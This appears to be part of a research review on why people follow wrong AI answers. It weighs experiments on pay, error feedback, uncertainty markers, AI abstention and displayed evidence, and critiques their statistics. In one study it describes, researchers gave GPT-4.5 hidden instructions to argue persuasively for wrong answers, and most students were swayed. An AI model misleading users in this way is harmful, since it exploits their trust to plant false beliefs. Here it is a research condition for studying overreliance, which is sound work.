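After the puzzles, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Across the three studies, people with higher trust in AI were more likely to follow a wrong answer, and people with higher need for cognition or fluid intelligence were more likely to override it and solve the puzzle. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of surrender over offloading by 4.4. The same increase in need for cognition multiplied them by 0.46, and in fluid intelligence by 0.37.

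These links fit the cost-benefit model reasonably well. People who trust AI presumably assume a lower p, the chance of an error. People with higher fluid intelligence are more likely to find the error if they look, which raises d. People who enjoy thinking find it less of an effort, which lowers the cost, c.

The evidence for trust is the most consistent. In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition used the chatbot less and were more accurate when it was wrong, but need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people followed an answer once they had asked for it. In Study 2, trust predicted whether people followed answers, but need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not. Study 2 also includes a comparison that overstates the evidence on need for cognition. The difference between frequent and infrequent users is highly significant, but the test has more than 2,000 degrees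 of freedom for 485 people, so it evidently counts each person several times. A separate analysis found only a weak tendency in the same direction (p = 0.10).

The order of events is a particular problem for the trust ratings, because participants gave them after working with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Low trust may have led people to catch more errors, but catching errors may also have lowered their trust. In Study 3, the feedback group had also just learned which of their answers were wrong. Measuring trust before the task would have avoided this problem.

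Study 1 also measured the need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers. People who scored higher followed the chatbot more often once they had consulted it (p = 0.036). This slightly supports Xu and colleagues' argument that smooth conclusions satisfy this desire too soon, but the result is modest and comes from one study. The trait did not predict how often people opened the chat or how accurate they were.

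### Criticism and replication

Shimabukuro objects that Shaw and Nave never show that cognitive surrender differs in its effects from automation bias, the long-studied tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it matters less when judging pay and feedback, because they would be just as useful against automation bias.

His objection to the puzzles matters more. Most questions people ask chatbots are open-ended, and few have a wrong answer that nearly everyone finds tempting. The puzzles are also unusually easy to check. A participant who suspects the answer of 10 cents can test it with one addition, whereas Maxim would have had to leave the chat and find the embassy's website. Where errors are harder to find, the same pay and feedback might make people try harder without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.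 Shaw told Dolan that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't map how people use AI in everyday life, and that he and Nave plan field studies in medicine, law and education.

No journal appears to have published the paper by October 2026, and no independent team appears to have repeated Study 3. In all three of the researchers' own experiments, participants' accuracy rose when the chatbot was right and fell when it was wrong. But the evidence for the effect of pay and feedback comes from one experiment with one set of puzzles.

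The method is easy to reuse, and Nave proposes in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?* that researchers use it to test other interventions. The most useful next experiment would randomly assign people to receive pay, feedback, both or neither, and record when each person opened the chat.

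## Experiments on paying users for accuracy

Several research teams have varied how much people earn for right answers without telling them afterwards which answers were right, so the results show the effect of payment without feedback. In two of these projects, people followed fewer wrong AI answers when more money was at stake. In another, a bonus worth an hour's pay made no clear difference. The amount at stake explains little of this difference in results. It seems to matter more whether people who try harder can find the error, or at least do better by ignoring the AI.

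### Early evidence from mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to overrely on AI by weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, much as in the inequality p × d × L > c. Other researchers had blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was right, and a simulated AI suggested an exit.

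In the experiment on stakes, 114 people worked on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. They earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct maze earned 50 cents. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% credible interval from 0.41 to 1.46. If these are log-odds, as the study's other estimates appear to be, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high at 1 cent as at 50.

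Each participant saw only about four wrong suggestions, two at each rate of pay. Everyone worked at both rates, so part of the difference may come from people making less effort when a maze paid a cent. Participants got no feedback during the paid mazes, but in a practice phase they learned after each maze whether they were right. The AI made a mistake during that practice, so they knew it could err before they started the paid mazes. In the model's terms, p was already above zero, so a larger L should have more effect.

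### Film questions with a misleading chatbot

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave participants no such practice. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that few texts on the internet mention, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The chatbot, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. Participants could decline any question by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank.

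The first two experiments had no stakes. In Study 1a, with 314 people, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the chatbot declined 6%. The chatbot failed to reply to about one request in ten, so the researchers ran Study 1b with 310 new participants, using three stored replies for each question. Participants declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

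Studies 2 to 4 added payments for half of the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2 (812 people), the researchers explained this rule once and asked for a confidence rating after every question. In Study 3 (843 people), they repeated the rule at every question and dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged people to guess. In the Study 3 results below, the share of wrong answers is calculated by subtracting the shares of right answers and declined questions from the total.

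| Study 3, share of all questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| No AI, stakes | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI, no stakes | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| AI, stakes | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

Among people with AI, stakes raised both accuracy and how often they declined to answer, and neither change looks like chance. But people with both AI and stakes still got about three questions in four wrong, compared with one in three for people with stakes and no AI. Under the payment rule, the group with AI would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions and the group without AI about 3 cents, while anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

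Stakes also made people consult the chatbot less often, on 4.53 of the six questions rather than 5.27. As in Shaw and Nave's experiment, part of the gain in accuracy may come from a change in which answers people consulted. If participants did as well when they did not ask the chatbot as people who had no AI, asking less often explains roughly 2 of the 5.5 points by which accuracy rose. The rest would come from rejecting advice that they had read.

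Study 4 (853 people) supports this reading, because the advice appeared beside every question whether participants wanted it or not. Stakes still doubled accuracy among people with AI, from 7.2% to 14.3%. Among people without AI, accuracy was 27.1% with or without stakes. Marcoccia and colleagues write at one point that stakes helped when AI was unavailable, but their numbers show the opposite. Stakes helped both groups only in Study 2, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 17.3% with AI and from 27.6% to 33.4% without it.

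Stakes probably did little for people without AI because effort helps little on these questions. For example, someone who has never seen *Momo* can't deduce the colour of the turtle. People with AI could gain more because they could rely on their memory instead of copying a wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI reduces people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity for it. They did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, which would also raise accuracy. Looking up answers is unlikely to be the main explanation, since people without AI could have done the same and gained nothing from stakes in Studies 3 and 4.

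None of this shows that stakes made participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only two of the eighteen stored replies matched an answer the researchers accepted, so the experiments can't usefully measure how often participants rejected right advice. A participant who only became more distrustful, like Ana in the earlier example, would have done better here. If the chatbot had been right 80% of the time, the same distrust would have led people to replace correct answers with guesses that were right about 27% of the time.

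### Whether AI weakens the effect of stakes

Before each of Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that stakes would make people decline to answer more often, since a wrong answer now cost money. They also predicted that this effect would be weaker among people with AI, because a fluent answer would tempt them to respond despite the risk, but this second prediction failed.

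| Rise in declining with stakes | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.8 points | 8.9 points | 4.8 points |
| With AI | 0.4 points | 6.2 points | 6.0 points |

The gap between the two rows was not statistically significant in any of the three studies. In Study 2, stakes hardly changed how often either group declined, perhaps because participants read the rule only once. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes raised the rate of declining by about 6 points among people with AI, close to the rise among people without it. In an average of the three studies, weighted towards the more precise ones, the rise was about 2 points smaller with AI (margin of error about 4 points). AI may weaken the effect slightly, but it clearly doesn't cancel it. The proportional effect was larger with AI. In Study 3, the rate of declining more than quadrupled among people with AI and rose by less than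 a third among people without it.

AI access and stakes thus seem to work largely independently. In Studies 3 and 4, access to AI lowered the rate of declining to answer by more than 30 points, and stakes restored about 6 of those points. The confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest why stakes had so little effect. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with stakes alone rated their confidence at 37.7 out of 100 on average, while those with both AI and stakes rated theirs at 73.5, and someone that confident should answer.

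Raising both the reward and the penalty to $10 would not change that, because the break-even point would still be 50%. Larger stakes could work only by making her reconsider whether 74% is realistic, and the stakes in Study 2 barely affected confidence among people with AI (75.9 without stakes, 73.5 with them). Making the penalty larger than the reward would raise the break-even point. If a wrong answer cost 30 cents and a right one earned 10, she would need to be 75% sure before answering. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test unequal amounts.

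The participants' confidence was misplaced but may have been reasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed this chatbot were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants could not know in advance how often it was wrong, and newer chatbots did much better when the researchers tested them on these questions in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all correctly gave a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, the team colours in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. By the researchers' account, all three failed to identify the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. People used to such chatbots have some reason to believe a confident answer. In Fok and Weld's terms, the participants did badly on an outcome-graded standard but perhaps reasonably on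 a strategy-graded one.

### When extra effort does not find the error

The clearest null result comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking. Prolific participants judged whether single sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Some worked without assistance, and others had help from an AI assistant that had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

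Raters in the bonus groups could earn an extra payment equal to their hourly rate if they rated at least six sentences and were right on at least 80% of them. Jain and colleagues do not give the hourly rate or the size of the bonus groups, but the study's ten main groups averaged 72 people each.

The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy. Unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time without it and 68.9% with it. For raters who saw only search results and quotations, the figures were 73.3% and 72.4%. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict averaged 69.8% without the bonus and slightly less with it.

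The bonus did not reduce overreliance either. Jain and colleagues measured overreliance by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences where the assistant's verdict was wrong. Seeing the assistant's reasoning and verdict cut the odds of a correct rating by about 54% without the bonus and about 67% with it. The reduction was larger with the bonus partly because unassisted raters were more accurate on these sentences with the bonus (67.1%) than without it (61.4%). That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons.

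The payment seems to have made raters spend longer on each sentence, but it did not make them much more accurate. Some may already have been careful, since the researchers had told everyone why fact-checking matters, asked them to put quality before quantity, and warned those with the assistant that it could mislead them. The task may also have been too hard for extra time to help, since a rater could search for longer and still not find a decisive source.

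The structure of the bonus also gave raters only a weak incentive to improve. If all sentences are equally difficult, a rater who is right 70% of the time and rates 14 sentences, about an hour's work in this study, has about a 16% chance of getting the 12 right answers she needs for the bonus. Raising her accuracy to 75% would increase that chance to 28%, but staying at 70% and rating only six sentences would increase it to 42%. She could therefore gain more by rating fewer sentences than by becoming somewhat more accurate. The assisted bonus groups also worked a week later than the groups without a bonus, so something other than the bonus could have affected the comparison.

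Which parts of the assistant's output raters saw affected their accuracy more than the bonus did. Some raters saw only its search results and quotations, without its verdict. They were more accurate than unassisted raters when the verdict was right (79.3% versus 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% versus 61.5%).

Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that making answers easier to check had a large effect. In their largest mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced overreliance, because participants could see where the line went through a wall. In small mazes, the highlighting made no difference because people could easily solve the mazes themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help because they took so much work to follow. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong suggestion. In the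 experiment on pay, the estimated effect of highlighting was 2.47, compared with 0.93 for the fifty-fold increase in pay.

The cost-benefit model makes this result less surprising. Suppose the AI errs 20% of the time, a check catches 80% of the errors, and a participant values her time at $12 an hour, the project's usual rate. Checking is then worth about half a second of her time when a maze pays 1 cent, and about 24 seconds when it pays 50 cents. She may be able to follow a highlighted path in 24 seconds, but solving a maze of 2,500 squares could easily take longer, so higher pay helps more when the check is also quick.

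### Paying people to work alone

Holstein and colleagues, who showed that effort can make it rational to defer to a less accurate AI, propose a different kind of payment as a remedy. They keep a reward for any right answer and add a bonus, θ, which a person earns only if she chooses to solve the problem herself and gets it right. In their model she then does at least as well by accepting the AI's answer whenever

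P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ) / (γ + β).

The bonus offsets the effort of solving, λ. With the earlier example's numbers (P_H = 80%, λ = 2 cents, γ + β = 20 cents), a bonus of 2.5 cents offsets the effort exactly (2.5 × 0.8 = 2), so the user defers to the AI only when it is at least as accurate as she is. A bonus of 5 cents is too large, because she would then do better to solve the problem herself even if the AI were right 89% of the time.

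With payment for accuracy, a right answer earns the same amount however the user reached it, but the bonus makes it worth more if she chose not to accept the AI's answer. The bonus therefore rewards working alone, which is different from checking the AI's answer against her own reasoning.

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 people on Prolific, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. If they chose to classify it, the AI's answer disappeared. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The second group earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had classified the photograph themselves, whatever the AI's confidence. The third group also earned 3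 pence, but their bonus for classifying a photograph correctly themselves was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum total was £1.80 in every group, and wrong answers were not penalised.

| | Pay for accuracy only | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
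| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accepted the AI's answer where it usually beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer directly, but overall accuracy changed by only about 1 point. Many participants chose to solve the problem and then submitted the answer the AI had just shown them. Some said they did this to get the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. The rates in the second row overstate this gaming, because a person who solves the problem honestly will often reach the same answer as the AI. Still, a low acceptance rate in this experiment doesn't mean people ignored the AI.

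Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly raised accuracy and the uniform bonus significantly lowered it, but the evidence is weaker than these results suggest. The targeted bonus had a standardised effect of 0.09. With 60 people in each group, that would ordinarily give a t statistic of about 0.5, far from significance, but the researchers report 5.04. They weighted participants by how precisely they had measured each one, and the test seems to have counted those weights as extra people. The 7-point gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but it would also not be significant in an ordinary test. The fall in direct acceptance is large enough to be significant in any reasonable test.

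The targeted bonus is still the better idea, because it pays for independent work where the AI is likely to be wrong. To use it, an employer would need to know when the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Even with targeting, participants accepted the AI's answer less often in cases where the AI was usually better than people. They also reported more mental effort than the baseline group and completed fewer photographs (23.6 on average, compared with 25.4).

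### Size, penalties and the chance of finding the error

The four projects differ in several ways at once, so a comparison can only suggest which differences matter.

| | Stake | Penalty for a wrong answer | Could thought alone expose the error? | Change with the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 50 cents per right answer, compared with 1 cent | None | Yes, by tracing the path | Fewer wrong suggestions followed |
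| Marcoccia and colleagues | 10 cents per right answer, compared with nothing | 10 cents | No, it took memory or another source | Accuracy with AI up by 5 to 7 points |
| Jain and colleagues | An extra hour's pay for 80% accuracy, compared with no bonus | None, apart from missing the bonus | Seldom, it usually took a web search | No significant change in overall accuracy or overreliance |
| Holstein and colleagues | 3 or 6 pence extra for solving alone, compared with accuracy pay only | None | Often, by looking closely at the photograph | Far less direct acceptance, little change in accuracy |

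Larger stakes did not reliably produce larger effects. Ten cents changed behaviour in the film experiments, while an hour's pay had little effect on the fact-checkers. Only Marcoccia and colleagues deducted money for mistakes, which gave people a reason to decline when unsure. They introduced the reward and the penalty together, so their results can't show whether losing 10 cents matters more than not gaining 10 cents.

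The chance of finding the error fits the results better. Pay reduced overreliance in the mazes, where participants could see the right answer by looking carefully. It had little effect in fact-checking, where even a diligent rater might not find the evidence. The film questions seem to be an exception, because accuracy rose even though thinking could not reveal the answer. But the chatbot in that experiment was so unreliable that people gained by ignoring it, even without finding specific errors.

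Raising the reward for accuracy has therefore helped either when people could check the answer with reasonable effort or when the AI was bad enough that they were right to distrust it. Neither applies to someone using a mostly accurate chatbot for questions she can't easily check, and these experiments give little reason to think that pay alone would help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Having to justify a decision

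At work, people may have to explain a decision to a manager or client, which gives them a reason besides money to be accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Participants who were held accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids and made fewer commission errors, which means following an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. None of the four projects on pay asked participants to justify an answer to anyone, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unknown whether reputational stakes would have more effect than their 10-cent incentive.

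Accountability could work better than a small payment, because a person who expects to give reasons has to look for some. In the model, she may become more likely to find the error (d) and also have more to lose from it (L). But the effect probably depends on which reasons her audience accepts. If "the AI recommended it" is a good enough excuse, following the AI is safer for her, because she would find it harder to defend overriding an answer that turned out to be right. If her audience asks what evidence she checked, she has a reason to scrutinise every answer.

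To test which kind of accountability helps users tell correct AI answers from wrong ones, experimenters could tell some participants that they will have to explain their answers, and vary whether the AI's advice counts as an explanation. Professionals who pass on AI errors have faced sanctions, a harsher form of accountability, but these cases have no control group, so they can't show which kind helps.

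## Experiments on error feedback and signs of doubt in the answer

Other researchers have given people error signals without raising the stakes, the opposite of the payment experiments. Outcome feedback arrives after the user has decided, so she mainly learns from it how often the AI errs. A sign of doubt comes with the answer, so she can use it to decide which answers to check. It may be highlighted words, a hedge such as "I'm not sure", a visible contradiction or a refusal to answer.

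Someone who knows only that an AI errs half the time has the same reason to distrust all of its answers, so the error rate doesn't help her tell right answers from wrong ones. A good sign of doubt would let her reject the wrong answers and keep the rest.

### Outcome feedback without pay

The best evidence on feedback alone comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The participants were psychology undergraduates, and the paper describes no reward for right answers. Each student answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and answered those again. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had hidden instructions on which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or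 never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, to measure how far its record affected the students' trust.

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned after each conversation whether their final answer was right. In the fifth conversation, the assistant persuaded 95% of them if its earlier answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right and 61% if all had been wrong. In Experiment 2, 128 students got no feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the assistant's influence, even though those answers were to questions the students had felt most confident about.

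The two experiments ran at different times, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It was also a harder test of the assistant's influence, because the last question was one the student had already answered correctly with very high confidence (95 out of 100 on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

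| Students who gave up a right answer | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, after an always-right record | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, after an always-wrong record | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, after an always-right record | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, after an always-wrong record | 6% | 16% |

Feedback protected students from the bad assistant but made them more likely to be misled when the good one erred. Of the students who had seen the good assistant proved right four times, two-thirds gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of after it gave a wrong one. Feedback thus changed how much students trusted the assistant as a whole, much as Ana's cue did in the earlier example, except that feedback could also raise trust.

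These results are weak evidence about discrimination, because it was sensible to trust every answer from an assistant that had always been right and to distrust every answer from one that had always been wrong. Experiment 1 is more informative, since the assistant's last answer was right for about half of the students. With feedback, students followed 82% of its wrong answers and 76% of its right ones, so discrimination was about minus 6 points, which is not reliably different from zero. The assistant with the mixed record is the closest match to Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Students followed 71% of its wrong answers and about 87% of its right ones (calculated by subtraction). That is better discrimination, but this group had only 44 people.

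Jones and colleagues had chosen last questions that the students were least confident about, so the students had little to go on. On the first question, they were much more confident and told right answers from wrong ones fairly well, before receiving any feedback. Across the first two experiments, when an answer to that question contradicted their own, they adopted it 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. So students who knew something about the subject could sometimes spot a bad argument without outcome feedback.

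Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined feedback with pay, so it left open what feedback does alone. In the GPT-4.5 experiment, when the assistant was right half the time, feedback alone seems to have reduced persuasion on the last question from 88% to only 80%, a difference that could easily be chance. That fits the suggestion that pay and feedback strengthen each other. The comparison is loose, though, because GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade and could answer objections, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short explanation. As the table shows, students who had learned that the assistant was always wrong still followed it more often after a conversation than after a bare hint.

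With feedback, students adjusted within a few questions. They sided with the always-wrong assistant in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, while for the always-right assistant the rate rose from 80% to 95%. Without feedback, the rates did not change systematically. Students trusted all the assistants fairly highly at the start, so feedback mostly gave them reasons to withdraw trust.

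In Experiment 2, students who got no feedback judged the always-right assistant to be wrong less often than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed all three equally in the last conversation.

### One error and algorithm aversion

Researchers once worried more that people would abandon a good system after a single mistake, a tendency that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called algorithm aversion in 2015. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) describes how people who watched a human and an algorithm make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster. According to *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people avoided the algorithm's forecasts after an error even when they noticed that it was outperforming the human. In this case, seeing an error led to underreliance on the better forecaster.

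Later findings are less uniform. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a follow-up in which people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its advice. Other researchers found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer advice from a machine. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) treats both tendencies as depending on context, but it also cites a 2021 finding by Renier and colleagues that people quickly lose trust in algorithms after an error, whether serious or trivial.

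The loss of trust after an error may not last. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), people received investment advice over a series of days from either an algorithm or a human expert. Adoption started at about 57% for both and rose faster for the algorithm, which was 16 points ahead by day 7, when its advice visibly failed. The human's advice failed too, and adoption fell to 54% for the algorithm and 56% for the human. By day 10 it had recovered to 65% and 58%. The failure therefore erased the earlier gains in adoption, but people did not lastingly penalise the algorithm for being a machine.

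In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%), and that a good track record helped AI advisers more than human ones. These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms, although the AI may have given better arguments than the students who played the human advisers.

The meaning of "algorithm aversion" has also broadened. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses it for any rejection of correct algorithmic advice, whether or not the person has seen the algorithm err, so it means the same as underreliance. The rate of such rejection was about 45% both at the United States Military Academy and among the general public, and in both groups it was more common than following incorrect advice. For people like these, an error signal that only lowers trust would lead them to reject correct advice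 even more often.

### Scepticism, checking and reliance

Several things have to happen before a sign of doubt in an AI answer improves a user's decision. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A user can be sceptical but never check, or check but miss the error. She can also reject an answer without finding an error in it.

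Most experiments measure only the last step, whether people rely on the AI's answer. Blanchard and colleagues' table lists 18 studies, of which two examined scepticism, six examined verification and nearly all examined reliance. So when people follow the AI less after seeing a cue, researchers often infer that the cue made them sceptical. Source citations and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations on their own could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail looked promising, and general warnings had the weakest effects. This pattern fits the cost-benefit model, because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete.

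Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured several of these steps in one experiment. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three groups also saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

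| | No marking | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden | 48.3% | 44.9% | 48.1% | 42.7% |
| Right answers overridden | 17.3% | 23.4% | 18.0% | 11.4% |
| Discrimination | 31.0 points | 21.5 points | 30.1 points | 31.3 points |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

None of the markings improved discrimination or accuracy. The drop in discrimination with a single score was not statistically significant. Highlighting words was meant to encourage caution, but it shifted people's criterion towards agreeing with the AI, raising agreement by about 6 points on both right and wrong answers.

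When the reasoning steps were scored, people opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without marking, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Yet they were less confident in their own answers and agreed with the AI no more often, so measuring reliance alone would not have revealed the change in checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores let people judge reliability without leaving the page. If so, the scores replaced one kind of checking with another that was no more successful.

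Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to uncertainty marking in general. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed. The researchers also did not select answers for the quality of the uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to show users what current methods produce, including high confidence scores on wrong answers. More accurate estimates might have worked better.

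Wording may matter as well as accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a model's "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The first version sounds more like a person hesitating, a cue people already know how to use.

Showing users the parts of a piece of advice, so they can see where the parts disagree, has not solved the problem either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people used an AI that combined several kinds of data and was right 75% of the time. With one display, they overrode 43.8% of its wrong recommendations and 32.2% of its right ones. With another, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. People were about equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones with both displays, as the gap between the two rates was about 12 points with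 the first and 13 with the second. But the second display led to more correct decisions (67% instead of 62%) because people followed a mostly accurate AI more often.

### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

A system can also signal doubt by declining to answer. If it declined whenever it was likely to be wrong, its remaining answers would deserve more trust, but users might also take the refusals as a sign that the whole system is weak. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to the answers such a system gives in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

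The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each problem had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. In the control group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other group, it showed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise only when it judged its input to be useful. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. The researchers counted advice as accepted when a participant switched to the recommended option. Participants never learned whether their choices were right.

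The effect of abstention depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, whom the researchers counted as experts, acceptance was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with abstention. Among the other 340, it was 73.4% and 68.1%. The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.016), but the small fall among non-experts was not statistically significant. Accuracy before seeing the advice did not predict who would respond well to abstention, so self-rated expertise seems to have mattered more than skill.

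Abstention appears to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice when their first choice was wrong. Acceptance rates were initially similar, at 56.7% with constant advice and 60.6% with abstention. Later, acceptance fell to 41.4% with constant advice and rose to 67.2% with abstention. This part of the analysis uses only 182 decisions, and the fall under constant advice was only marginally significant (p = 0.082).

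Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to reduced mental effort. A confident user has to weigh each recommendation against her own opinion, and a break from advice spares her some of that work. Experts did report less burden with abstention (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), while non-experts reported no change. But the researchers estimate that the reduced burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the total rise of about 15 in experts' acceptance. They estimated almost no effect by other routes, but they assumed that any such effect was the same for experts and non-experts, and three-quarters of participants were non-experts. Something else may therefore have changed the experts' behaviour.

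Abstention did not detectably raise experts' confidence in the AI compared with non-experts', so greater faith in the remaining advice does not obviously explain the result. In the cost-benefit model, abstention may have lowered the cost of considering advice (c) without much changing the perceived chance of an error (p).

The experiment can't show whether abstention helps users tell good advice from bad, because the AI's advice was never wrong. Experts in the abstention group more often ended with a good choice, relative to non-experts, but accepting more of this advice could hardly do any harm. The researchers also chose at random when the AI would abstain, so its abstentions gave no information about which answers were doubtful.

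If the AI made mistakes, the same rise in acceptance would be worthwhile only if abstention removed enough of them. Suppose experts accept right and wrong advice equally often, at the rates in this experiment. Abstention would then have to remove more than 28% of the wrong answers (1 − 38.2/53.3) for experts to adopt fewer of them than with constant advice. A system that abstains on easy cases, or at random, could leave its most confident users worse off.

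### Evidence beside the answer

Sources are a different kind of signal because they can reveal doubt only if users read them, and users often don't. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants clicked a link on only 10% to 28% of occasions. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), they tried to make reading easier by placing the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict.

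The 208 participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open each of two evidence documents with one click. Some also got a written explanation of the verdict, others got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest got only the verdict and a certainty score.

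Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Explanations reduced reading, since 83% of people without one opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. People who trusted the AI more reported using the evidence less, although the link was fairly weak (r = −0.29).

Participants accepted 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. Discrimination, the gap between these two rates, was about 38 points, far above the 13 points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The gap was much the same whether participants saw either of the two explanations or none.

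The evidence probably contributed, but the experiment had no group without evidence. Rejecting a verdict was also unusually easy, because the alternative was to "do more research", which did not commit participants to another answer. Warren and colleagues introduced this choice after trial sessions in which people were asked to judge the claims themselves and did so by reading the evidence and ignoring the AI. They also told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, which users cannot assume about links in a chatbot's reply.

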